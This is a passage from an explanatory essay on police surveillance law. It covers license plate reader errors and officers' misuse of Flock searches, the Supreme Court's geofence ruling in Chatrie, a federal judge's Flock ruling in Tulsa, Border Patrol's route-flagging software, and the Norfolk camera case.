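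Roseville reports that none of its misreads led to a stop or an arrest. If so, a false alert there takes some of a dispatcher's time but doesn't affect the driver. The danger is greater where officers don't check the plate. It is also greater where the hot list is wrong, since looking carefully at the plate won't reveal that a car is no longer stolen.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made more than 210 million reads. Alerts in police cars led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles and to 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hot list, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Often the owner had already gotten the car back, but nobody had removed the plate from the list.

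404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats those 161 alerts as 161 people whom police pulled over. The inspector general counted alerts, not stops, and found that the department does not fully record what officers do after an alert, so the number of stops is uncertain. The stops that did happen may have been much more frightening than a speeding stop, because officers who believe a car is stolen often call for backup and air support and order the driver out.

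Because agencies share hot lists, one department's mistake can also lead to a stop in another state. Police in Minnesota pulled over a car journalist, Joel Feder, because a department in California had entered the plate of the car he was reviewing as stolen. The Institute for Justice has documented at least 31 stops of innocent drivers after plate reader errors. Camera misreads caused about a third of them, according to the Reason Foundation, and most of the rest happened because people entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed.

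An accurate record can mislead police too. In Bow Mar, Colorado, a camera correctly recorded a truck like Chrisanna Elser's driving through town around the time someone stole a package. An officer issued her a summons and declined to look at dashcam and doorbell footage that supported her account. The department dropped the case after she spent two weeks gathering evidence.

### Officers who searched for people they knew

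For months, Marci Bakely could not work out how her ex-boyfriend, the police chief of a small town in Georgia, always knew where she had been. She had a mechanic check her car for trackers. In 2024 the chief admitted to having looked her up on Flock, but insisted he had done it only once. She later found her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes police search logs obtained through public records requests. The chief had searched for her and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m.

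The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, the alleged targets were wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. One Wisconsin officer allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic.

The Institute for Justice's database has grown to 279 incidents. These include wrongful stops and faulty data sharing as well as searches officers ran for personal reasons, so they are not all comparable. In one of the more extreme recent cases, prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, obtained an indictment on 100 felony counts against an officer who had allegedly run more than 10,000 searches on his ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances.

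Flock replies that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. This is true of the 46 known cases, about one in 3,000 users, but the number of known cases depends heavily on whether anybody looks. In Hall County, Georgia, seven employees of the sheriff's office were fired or resigned over Flock searches in August and September 2026 alone. One county can't establish a national rate, but seven people in one sheriff's office would be surprising if the true rate were one in 3,000.

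### Searches for immigration authorities

Nearly every department prohibits personal searches, but searches on behalf of federal immigration agents may be official police work in one state and illegal in another. California bars its police from sharing plate data with federal agencies. But in October 2025, researchers at the University of Washington reported that a Flock pilot program had let federal agencies search local police data without the departments' knowledge or consent.

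The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that the city would have difficulty ruling out something similar. Most of the police department's readers are Axon cameras inside police cars, and officers search their data through Flock's software. The department could not produce a written agreement setting out how Flock must protect the data or who else may see it.

Blocking federal accounts would not fully solve the problem, because someone with access can run a search for someone without it. One of the Hall County deputies resigned after running ten such searches for a co-worker. A local officer could do the same for an immigration agent, and the log would contain only the local officer's name and whatever reason he typed.

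### Do the logs catch abuse?

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that the Georgia chief's case shows the safeguards working, because investigators used the audit log against him. An audit log records who searched a police database, when, and for what stated reason. On this view, plate readers have made it easier to detect a kind of abuse that existed before them.

Police abused databases before Flock existed. The Associated Press found in 2016 that agencies had fired, suspended or forced out employees more than 325 times in three years for misusing confidential databases, often to check on romantic interests. In 2013, Minnesota's legislative auditor found that over half of the 11,000 people who used the state's law enforcement databases had made searches that suggested misuse but did not prove it. That share is far higher than one in 3,000.

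The Minnesota figure also weakens Langley's argument, since the auditor couldn't have found those patterns unless the older database had kept usable records too. Outsiders can now read some of the logs, which seems to be new. In Milwaukee, prosecutors say an officer searched 179 times for a woman he was dating and her former partner, and typed "investigation" each time. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports that the case began when one of the victims looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked. Milwaukee police then took away most officers' access to the database, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

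Reporters have prompted several other cases. An officer in Pinellas County, Florida, came under investigation after journalists noticed odd patterns in the department's audit data. Departments in Illinois and Florida put officers on leave after reporters asked about particular searches. Internal audits have also caught people, including in Hall County and in Lynn, Massachusetts. So reading the logs does expose abuse, provided that the reader has no reason to protect the officer.

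Search logs often go unread. In 2020, California's state auditor examined four agencies and found that none had ever audited a user's searches. According to Maass and Tsukayama, who wrote about the audit at the time, the four were the Los Angeles and Fresno police and the Sacramento and Marin county sheriffs. Six years later, the inspector general in Los Angeles found that the police department's audit division, which is supposed to check plate reader use periodically, had issued one report, in 2022. Another unit reviews certain search terms every month, but officers choose what they type.

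In one Missouri city, officers gave a one-word reason for 85% of searches, and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which together made up nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason, and the Institute for Justice found no sign that anyone had noticed. Most of these searches may have been proper, but an auditor can't tell from the log.

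In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional feature that flags patterns such as repeated searches for the same vehicle or searches by off-duty officers, instead of relying on the reason an officer gives for a search. Mourtgos and Adams credit it with leading one Georgia department to fire five officers. It would probably have flagged one chief's 600 searches for the same two cars, but in a small department the warning might have gone to the chief. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective had been investigating a colleague's plate reader searches. Prosecutors charged the detective with running 20 improper searches of his own, each of which he had logged as "test" or "training".

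Outside audits avoid this problem. In 2025, the Illinois secretary of state audited a sample of searches and found that immigration agents were getting Flock data in violation of state law. Mourtgos and Adams want such audits to be mandatory. They note that the FBI already audits agencies that use its databases and can cut off those that break the rules, but nobody does this for plate readers.

Even a good audit can detect misuse only after the search has happened. The chief searched Bakely's movements for about 13 months, and the system logged every search. A judge denied Bakely a restraining order because she couldn't prove that the abuse was continuing.

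### Where the cameras stand, and where they are coming down

Cities rarely publish the locations of their plate readers, but in November 2025 a federal judge unsealed a list of 614 Flock cameras in the Hampton Roads region of Virginia, which includes Norfolk. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) mapped the cameras and found that predominantly Black and high-poverty neighborhoods had a disproportionate share.

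The study is descriptive, so it can't determine why the cameras are where they are. Police may have put them where they had recorded more crime, or on busy roads that happen to run through poorer neighborhoods. The type of road affected who got tickets from Chicago's speed cameras, but plate readers record everyone who passes, however they drive. People who live among many cameras have their movements recorded in more detail and have more chances of triggering a false alert.

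Many local governments have reconsidered using Flock's license plate readers. Flagstaff, Arizona, and Hillsborough, North Carolina, dropped Flock in 2025, and Santa Cruz, Mountain View and several other California governments did so in 2026. Lincoln Park, Michigan, covered its cameras with black plastic bags while the city council considered what to do. The Los Angeles police became the largest department to leave Flock when they let their agreement expire after the inspector general's report.

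In December 2026, Flock told employees it would lay off about 28% of its staff. Voluntary departures had already cut the workforce by 18% in October. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company's troubles included police misuse and canceled contracts, and that Flock was about to launch another product to prevent abuse.

A city that drops Flock may still read license plates with other companies' equipment. Los Angeles, for example, also had Motorola cameras and about 1,500 police cars with Axon readers. Changing suppliers also won't stop officers from looking up former partners. Four of the 50 misuse cases that The Washington Post counted involved Flock's competitors.

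### The reason in the search box

The reason an officer enters when searching a plate reader database serves to justify the search, much as a minor traffic violation justifies a stop, but it is easier to come by. An officer has to wait for a violation before stopping a car, but can type "inv" (for "investigation") at any time to look up where the car has been. A driver can also dispute a stop in court, for example by arguing that she did signal before turning, but she can't dispute a search she has never heard about.

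The rules for plate reader searches are stricter than those for traffic stops in one respect. Prosecutions for misusing plate readers depend on the officer's motive, which doesn't matter under *Whren*. The Georgia chief could have lawfully run the same plate for a real investigation. Not every state makes such misuse a separate crime. Idaho's attorney general did not charge a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, partly because Idaho has no such law. The sheriff had said he was testing the system's reliability.

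Almost all of these cases involve private motives. An officer who looks up a stranger because the car seems out of place is doing police work of a sort, and can accurately give "investigation" as the reason. Such searches are the closest equivalent of a pretextual stop, but they are impossible to count when officers enter only one-word reasons.

Police have long used traffic stops to look for drugs, and in at least one case deputies used license plate reader records in much the same way. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to track a man's repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, unlike in Wisconsin. He had an outstanding warrant, so they had good reason to look for his car. But to justify searching it, they cited the trips as well as the marijuana they said they smelled. Driving to Michigan is legal, whereas a pretextual stop at least starts with something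 the driver did wrong.

Cities could require officers to justify their searches more specifically. Roseville officers must enter a case number and a purpose for every search. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, but a supervisor could check the search against the case file. The Institute for Justice has drafted a stricter model law. Police would need a warrant, rather than just a typed reason, to find out where a vehicle had been more than 24 hours earlier, with exceptions for stolen cars and emergencies.

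License plate readers also record driverless taxis, even those that never break a traffic law. The plate leads police to the company that owns the taxi, but they have to ask the company for its records to learn who was inside.

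## Geofence warrants and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

It is unclear whether police need a warrant for a driverless taxi company's records, because the Supreme Court's decisions on company records of people's movements concern phones. The latest decision, *Chatrie v. United States*, is about a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the devices that were in a given area at a given time.

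### From following a car to following a phone

The Court used to treat a drive on public roads as something anyone could watch. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a beeper to help tail a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court held that this was not a search. It added that more sophisticated surveillance might be different. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car without a warrant and tracked it for 28 days. The Court ruled against the police because they had physically intruded on the car, but five justices also thought tracking someone for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy.

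In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of Radio Shack robberies and obtained his cell tower records without having to touch his property. The records showed his location about 101 times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

The Court held that getting even seven days of these records was a search, but did not decide whether a shorter period would count. It also did not rule on tower dumps, which are lists of all the phones that connected to a particular tower. *Carpenter* therefore covered police tracing a known suspect's past movements, but did not settle the rules for police trying to find out who was at a crime scene.

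### The robbery in Midlothian

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man in a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. When she told him she couldn't get that much, he pulled out a gun, ordered everyone to the floor, and made the manager put $195,000 from a safe into a bag. He left on foot. Police learned from witnesses and video that he had come from the corner of a church next door and had seemed to be talking on a phone, but they couldn't find out anything more.

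On June 14, a Virginia magistrate gave them a geofence warrant for data from Google's Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when nobody was using the phone. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union. That is about 17 acres, and it included the church. Police followed a three-step process that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

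| Step | What Google gave the police | Period and area | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., inside the circle | 19 |
| 2 | More locations without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., anywhere | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | Not applicable | 3 |

Between steps, officers compared the phones' movements with what they knew about the robbery and chose whom to look at more closely. They first asked for the additional data on all 19 users. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the officers cut the list to nine only because Google insisted.

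Withholding names at the second step offers limited protection, because where a phone is kept overnight often reveals whose it is. Two hours of data may not include the night, but three of the nine phones traveled to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

One of the three names was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterwards. A federal grand jury charged him with the robbery, and he asked the court to suppress the data.

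Chatrie lost three times, for different reasons. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie then pleaded guilty and appealed. In *United States v. Chatrie* (2024), a divided three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit ruled that no search had occurred because he had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google.

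The full appeals court reconsidered the case in 2025 and split 7–7 on whether there had been a search. According to the *Geofence Warrants Casebook Update* (2026), it upheld the trial judge's decision in a single sentence, accompanied by eight concurring opinions and a dissent. Most of the seven judges who found a search thought the warrant was defective, but most also thought the good-faith exception applied.

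### Why the Court called it a search

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police had searched Chatrie's data. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons.

Kagan first compared Location History with the tower records in *Carpenter*. Location History could place a phone within about 20 meters. A circle of that radius has about 1/250 the area of the smallest tower zone in the earlier case. It also logged about 720 positions a day instead of 101, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. If the cruder records deserved protection, she reasoned, the better ones did too. (The positions are still estimates, and Google reports a margin of error for each, so a phone just outside a circle can appear to be inside it.)

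She also stressed how easily police could search the past. They have to choose a suspect before they start tracking with a GPS device, but with Location History they can wait until after a crime and then pick the place, as if an officer had been watching every church, home and protest march. Gorsuch asked why two hours of location data should need a warrant when an officer could have tailed Chatrie for two hours without one. The majority's best answer seems to be this ability to search the past, since nobody had any reason to tail him on the afternoon of the robbery.

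The federal government argued mainly that two hours was too short to reveal much about a person's life. Kagan replied that a single trip can reveal a great deal if it is to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer. Police can also choose which two hours to request, so a geofence around a gun show or a political rally would show who attended.

More fundamentally, she rejected the idea that a small enough intrusion is not a search. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In the 1967 wiretapping case that established the modern test for a search, police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If obtaining six hours of data did not count as a search, it would be unclear whether police could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

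The government weakened its position at oral argument by conceding that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, though it said Chatrie had not gone home. But police can't know where a phone went until they look, and the Court has long held that what police find can't determine whether they conducted a search.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. Chatrie had turned on Location History, an optional feature that only about a third of Google's account holders had enabled. Unlike Carpenter, he could have used a phone without creating these records.

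Kagan thought this choice meant little. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. The prompts didn't mention how often Google would record users' locations or that police might get the data. Kagan argued that almost everything else people do on a smartphone, including sending email and saving photos, also requires opting in to something. If opting in were enough to lose Fourth Amendment protection, little of what people do on their phones would still be protected. In her view, a person does not give up that protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

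Gorsuch would drop the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test and ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Google called it "your" information in its terms, and Chatrie could edit, delete or move it. Gorsuch compared this to handing car keys to a valet, who may park the car but doesn't own it. Under his approach, customers might have less constitutional protection if a company's terms of service gave them fewer rights over their data.

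### The case against the ruling

Justice Alito's dissent is most persuasive on voluntariness and bank records. He wrote that a person can avoid creating cell-tower records only by giving up the phone, but most Google users managed well without Location History. Chatrie let Google use his location for advertising in exchange for a service, and Google told its users that it might share the data with law enforcement. That resembles the arrangement between a bank and its customer, which the third-party doctrine covers.

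Justice Barrett joined that part of the dissent. In a short separate opinion, she wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but thought it did not protect data about public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

Writing only for himself, Alito asked how location data now differs from the other records companies hold. Card payments can show which clinics, churches and bars someone visits, yet the Fourth Amendment still doesn't require police to get a warrant for bank records. He was also unsure about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. The same question arises for the logs that AI assistants keep. The majority described location data as more revealing than bank records, but it did not explain why a year of card payments should get less protection than two hours of someone's movements. Kagan's sentence about ordinary phone use could cover many of these records,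 but the holding mentions only location.

Alito, joined by Justice Thomas on this point, also thought the Court should not have decided the question. Google had already changed Location History so that it could no longer answer such warrants, and the good-faith exception would almost certainly keep the evidence against Chatrie admissible anyway. Kagan answered that courts may settle a constitutional question first to guide police and magistrates, and that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider good faith. The ruling is useful to people other than Chatrie because police can ask other companies for location data.

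### Can a geofence warrant be valid?

The Court held that police conducted a search, but the search may still have been legal because they had a warrant. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on probable cause and on particularity, meaning how precisely the warrant limits what police may search.

The first step is difficult because police know something about the place but nothing about the people. The government says it needed only probable cause to believe that Google had information that would help solve the crime. Chatrie says this standard would let police examine everyone near a crime scene without a reason to suspect any of them. If the court accepts the government's view, the size of the circle and the length of the period will matter a great deal, because they determine how many uninvolved people police examine.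 The same warrant would be much harder to justify for a circle around a busy train station.

The second and third steps raise a different problem because the warrant set no criteria for choosing among the 19 users. It said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew about the crime. Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, concluded that both steps were unconstitutional because officers could get more data without persuading a magistrate that they had cause. They had much the same freedom to choose as an officer watching a line of speeding cars, and the main check on them was a company's policy.

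*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government and argued that there had probably been no search. Kerr thought a warrant could be valid if it covered a small enough area and a short enough time. He thought this one was probably valid at step one, but he too was less confident about step two, where he called its validity "unclear".

Police could solve much of this problem by going back to the magistrate for another warrant before Google turns over names. A county detective in Minnesota did so in another case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). A second warrant would take more time, but the magistrate could look at the actual movements of particular phones. The Supreme Court also left police free to skip the warrant in a real emergency.

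On remand, a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). By October 20, the court had received further briefing and scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026)). Even if the court finds the warrant invalid, it could again apply the good-faith exception and rule against Chatrie.

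### The Fifth Circuit's broader objection

Another appeals court has already ruled that no geofence warrant can be valid. *United States v. Smith* began with the robbery of a postal driver in Mississippi. Postal inspectors got a geofence warrant covering one hour and about 98,000 square meters, an area somewhat larger than the one in Midlothian. In August 2024, a month after the Fourth Circuit panel found no search in Chatrie's case, Judge King (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that police had conducted a search and the warrant was unconstitutional.

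The court called geofence warrants "modern-day general warrants". General warrants let 18th-century British officials search widely without naming a particular suspect or place, and the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent them. To find the phones inside the geofenced area, Google had to search the records of all its Location History users, about 592 million in 2018, none of whom the police had named.

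The disagreement is largely about whose data police search. If they search all 592 million accounts, drawing a smaller circle doesn't narrow the search, because Google's software still has to check every account. If they search only the accounts whose data Google hands over (19 in Midlothian), a narrow warrant could be reasonable.

The second view seems better, at least when nobody sees the records that don't match. Otherwise a warrant ordering a bank to find every payment to one suspected fraudster might also be a general warrant, since the bank would have to search all its customers' payments. Kerr (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants*, called the ruling "astonishing" and thought it might prohibit much more than geofencing. But the Fifth Circuit was right to worry about a database that lets police who have no suspect get the records of 592 million people searched.

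Rutherford reports in *Fifth Circuit Announces Geofence Warrants Are Unconstitutional ‘Modern-Day General Warrants’* that the defendants in *Smith* gained nothing from the decision because the court admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2025. *Chatrie* later confirmed that police had conducted a search in cases like theirs, but it neither adopted nor rejected the Fifth Circuit's view of the warrants. Police in the Fifth Circuit's states, Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, therefore face a stricter rule than police elsewhere.

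### How often police used them

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018, about 9,000 in 2019, and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021, they made up over a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Police used them to investigate murders, but also stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows.

Nobody seems to know how many people's data police saw. If the average warrant in 2020 had covered 19 users, as the one in Midlothian did, the total for that year would be over 200,000. The true number could be much higher or lower, because some warrants covered a few minutes and others several days. It is also unclear how often these warrants led police to the right person.

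Geofence warrants sometimes led police to the wrong suspect. Police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina in a murder investigation that relied on Google location data, and later released him. According to the James Madison Institute (2024), a Florida think tank that opposes these warrants, he lost his job and his car, couldn't finish school, and kept failing background checks. One case can't establish how common such mistakes are, but it illustrates the risk that police who start with a location may suspect someone only because his phone appeared to be nearby. In Midlothian, the data showed that Chatrie's phone was near the credit union, but police needed other evidence to show that he had robbed it.

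### Google moves the data

Google did more than any court to end geofence warrants for Location History. In 2023, it announced that it would cut the default storage period from 18 months to three and keep the data on users' devices instead of its servers. It began storing the data that way in July 2025, almost a year before the Supreme Court ruled. Google told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

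The change works because a geofence warrant depends on having everyone's records in one place. Google could search its central database for every phone near the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. When each phone keeps its own record, Google has no such database to search. Police could get the same information only by searching the phones one at a time, and they would first have to know whose phones to search, which is what they wanted to learn from the warrant. Once they have a suspect, they can still get a warrant for that person's phone.

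Unlike the Court's ruling, the redesign protects people even when police have probable cause. But it may let a robber who leaves no other clues get away. It also depends on Google, which could decide to store the data centrally again. A constitutional ruling is harder to undo and covers companies that don't want to give up the data they hold.

Many companies still collect location data. The U.S. Supreme Court mentions apps for maps, weather, fitness, fast food and ride-hailing as examples. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received geofence warrants, although a Fourth Circuit judge wrote in 2025 that Google was the only company known to have responded to one. Apple reported just 26 such warrants in 2023.

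*Chatrie* did not specifically address tower dumps, which wireless carriers can still provide. Before the ruling, federal courts disagreed about whether police needed a warrant for them. Much of Kagan's reasoning would apply, since a tower dump also lets police pick a place and a short period after the fact. Plate reader networks are harder to classify because they record only cars on streets, where *Knotts* found no expectation of privacy. Courts have begun to consider how far *Chatrie* applies to these networks.

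Police can also use a keyword warrant to ask a search engine who looked up an address before a crime there. Like geofence warrants, these start without a suspect, but moving location data onto phones does not prevent them.

Other companies may find it harder to copy Google's solution. Location History was mostly a diary for the user, so Google could leave it on the user's phone. A ride-hailing or driverless taxi company needs its own record of each trip to charge the passenger and settle disputes. It could delete the exact route soon after the ride, or store it separately from the passenger's name, but it couldn't easily avoid having a record. Ordering a ride by app is an ordinary use of a phone, which favors protection under Kagan's reasoning, even though the log tracks the company's own car.

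## Plate reader searches joined to traffic stops: the Tulsa case and the Border Patrol program

Three months after *Chatrie*, a federal judge in Oklahoma applied it to license plate readers. In *United States v. Kyle*, a sheriff's deputy looked up where a car had been over the previous month. The records gave him a reason to be interested in the driver, and he stopped her for a minor traffic violation, which gave him the legal power to do so.

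### The stop in Tulsa County

In May 2026, Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz was parked beside a highway when a Mazda with California plates went by. Judge Sara Hill later found that he had no reason to follow it other than the plates (Constantin, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, 2026). The car was a rental (Police1, *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment*, 2026), so the plates were weak evidence even of where the driver lived.

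Alaniz ran the plate through Flock, which returned more than 50 sightings from the past month in several states. The sightings showed a short trip from Locust Grove, Oklahoma, to the California-Arizona border and back toward Missouri.

He had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" to justify the search. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he had not yet seen a violation or found any evidence to investigate. Press accounts differ. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, writes that the deputy first saw the car change lanes without signaling, while Constantin reports that he stopped it for following another car too closely. Either violation would justify the stop under *Whren*. The order of events matters more for the search, because if Reason is right,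 the deputy cited a traffic violation before he had seen one.

Alaniz pulled the car over and searched Flock again. He gave the driver, Melisa Kyle, a warning, which would normally have ended the stop. But he questioned her about where she had been and told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. Kyle refused to let him search the car, so he made her wait there for a police dog. Officers then searched the car, found a large quantity of methamphetamine and arrested her. Prosecutors charged her with possessing it with intent to distribute.

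Officers usually can't check a driver's answer about where she has been, but plate reader records let them check some of it during this kind of roadside questioning. Alaniz already knew part of where Kyle had been, and Kyle couldn't tell how much. A driver who lies, forgets a stop or gets a date wrong gives the officer something he can call suspicious. Rental cars add another risk, because some of the sightings may be from an earlier customer's trips.

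### What Judge Hill decided

On October 1, 2026, Hill ruled that the traffic stop was lawful but that Alaniz had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Flock without a warrant and by prolonging the stop. She suppressed all the evidence he gathered after the Flock search began, including the drugs.

Under *Whren*, the deputy's motive gave Hill no grounds to invalidate the stop. She could still examine what he did before and after the stop, and in this case that was enough to exclude the evidence. A court that requires a warrant for the database search makes pretextual stops less useful without changing the rule on motive.

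The case against Kyle could fail even if a higher court disagrees with Hill about Flock. Under *Rodriguez*, an officer who has finished dealing with a traffic violation needs reasonable suspicion to keep the driver waiting for a dog. If an appeals court agreed that Alaniz lacked reasonable suspicion, it could exclude the drugs without deciding whether the Flock search was legal.

Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*. She said the Supreme Court had protected phone location records even though phones also move through public places in plain view. This was her answer to the usual argument for plate readers, that anyone can see a car on a public road. Like Google's database, Flock also recorded people long before police had a reason to suspect them. She described Flock as a tool that collects information about every vehicle passing a connected camera and provides it to police "on demand".

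Hill acknowledged that the cameras reveal less than a phone does. In her view, the constitutional problem arises when police can catalog someone's whereabouts over an extended period and use the information for any purpose. By that reasoning, police would not need a warrant for every use of a plate reader. An alert that a stolen car has just passed a camera, for example, doesn't give them a month of anyone's travels. But Hill did not draw a clear line between a short search and an extended one, so an officer can't learn from the ruling whether he needs a warrant to look up three days of sightings.

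Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that this was the first time a court had required a warrant for some plate reader searches. Hill's decision does not bind other courts. The Tenth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Oklahoma, has not decided the question. Three other federal courts in the state had ruled that such searches did not need a warrant.

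A warrant requirement would affect some investigations much more than others. Detectives looking for a robber's getaway car can tell a magistrate about the robbery and why they suspect the car, but Alaniz could have said only that a car had California plates.

### When software chooses the car

Alaniz picked the car himself, but the Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using software to pick cars from the records of a large network of plate readers. The software flags drivers whose starting point, destination and route fit a pattern the agency considers suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to find a reason to stop the car, such as speeding, a missed turn signal or an air freshener hanging from the mirror.

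One of the drivers was Alek Schott of Houston. In March 2022 he was driving home from a work trip when Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, pulled him over for supposedly drifting across the line at the edge of the highway. The Institute for Justice's *Schott v. Babb* (2023), the complaint in Schott's lawsuit, alleges that video shows his truck staying in its lane the whole time Babb could see it.

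Babb questioned Schott about his travel, work and family, and put him in the back of the patrol car while a dog sniffed the truck. According to the complaint, the deputies searched the truck without his consent and emptied every bag onto the floor. They kept him there for more than an hour and found nothing.

The lawsuit accuses the county of using traffic stops to search people it has no basis to suspect. The Associated Press later reported that the Border Patrol had asked for the stop after noticing Schott's overnight trip to South Texas. Babb testified that the state's traffic code offers thousands of reasons to stop a vehicle.

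The officers who stopped Michael Whren in 1993 became suspicious because of things they saw, such as a truck that waited too long at a stop sign. In the Border Patrol program, software can flag a car as suspicious before any officer has seen it. A minor violation then gives police a legal reason to stop the car. An overnight trip to South Texas is not a crime, and drifting over a line does not justify an hour's search, but the two together led to the search of Schott's truck.

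Dividing the work between two agencies also makes the real reason for a stop harder to discover. A deputy can write a truthful report about a missed turn signal without mentioning the federal agents who asked for the stop. The driver will probably argue in court about the turn signal, since he doesn't know that software flagged him. Even if he finds out, under *Whren* the deputy's motive doesn't affect whether the stop was lawful.

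As with hot list alerts, most of the drivers the software flags may be innocent even if it is good at finding smugglers. Suppose 10,000 drivers take quick trips to a border region in a month, and 50 of them are carrying drugs. If the software flags 500 of these drivers, including 40 of the smugglers, it has done far better than chance, but 460 of the 500, or 92%, are innocent. Outsiders can't easily learn the real error rate because a search that finds nothing rarely leads to a court case, though Schott's stop is on record because he sued.

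EPIC's *Amicus Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a brief from a privacy group in a different case, argues that modern plate readers are predictive policing systems, and that such systems entrench discrimination and hide how police make decisions. That description fits the Border Patrol program well, but it fits less well when a detective searches for the plate of a car that witnesses saw leaving a robbery.

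The program still depends on finding a violation. If Schott had been riding in a driverless taxi that never left its lane, the deputies would have needed another legal basis to stop it. They could have argued that his travel pattern amounted to reasonable suspicion. If courts accepted that argument, obeying every traffic rule would do little to protect people from these stops.

*Kyle* is only a partial answer to this. Hill found the extended stop unlawful even though Alaniz knew about the trip to California, but she also found that he needed a warrant for the travel records. Another judge might allow police to use travel records they had obtained lawfully.

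### Baltimore's planes and Norfolk's cameras

Most judges have rejected arguments like the one Hill accepted. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia wrote one of the most detailed opinions, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued to stop the city from recording their movements with its 176 Flock cameras. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2025) wrote that people in Norfolk "live under a suffocating atmosphere of surveillance."

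Davis had to consider a decision that binds federal courts in Virginia, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph the city from planes, which covered about 90% of it for an estimated 12 hours a day. The company kept the images for 45 days, and people and cars appeared in them only as blurred dots.

The Fourth Circuit ruled that police conducted a search when they accessed these images. They could follow a dot and use other information to identify the person. The majority compared the program to putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city, at least while they were outdoors in daylight. It distinguished the program from ordinary security cameras and from an officer tailing someone for a while. The court was closely divided, and Baltimore had already stopped the flights because of their mixed results.

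Baltimore's planes could follow a person continuously but could not identify anyone directly. Flock's cameras usually identify a car immediately but lose it as soon as it drives out of view, and Davis thought this limitation was decisive. He compared Norfolk's system to laying a black sheet with 75 holes over each of Baltimore's aerial photographs.

Norfolk's cameras are grouped into 75 clusters, with up to four cameras at one intersection. The city has about 1,700 miles of road, or one cluster for every 23 miles. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Norfolk ordinarily keeps the data for no more than 21 days. In a typical period of that length, the cameras captured each car's full plate two or three times a day.

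On days with more than one capture, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Davis concluded that police could not tell from such records where a trip began or ended, or where the driver stopped in between. *Carpenter* involved 101 location points a day, 30 to 50 times as many as in Norfolk. He found that Norfolk's cameras were not yet intrusive enough to violate the Constitution.

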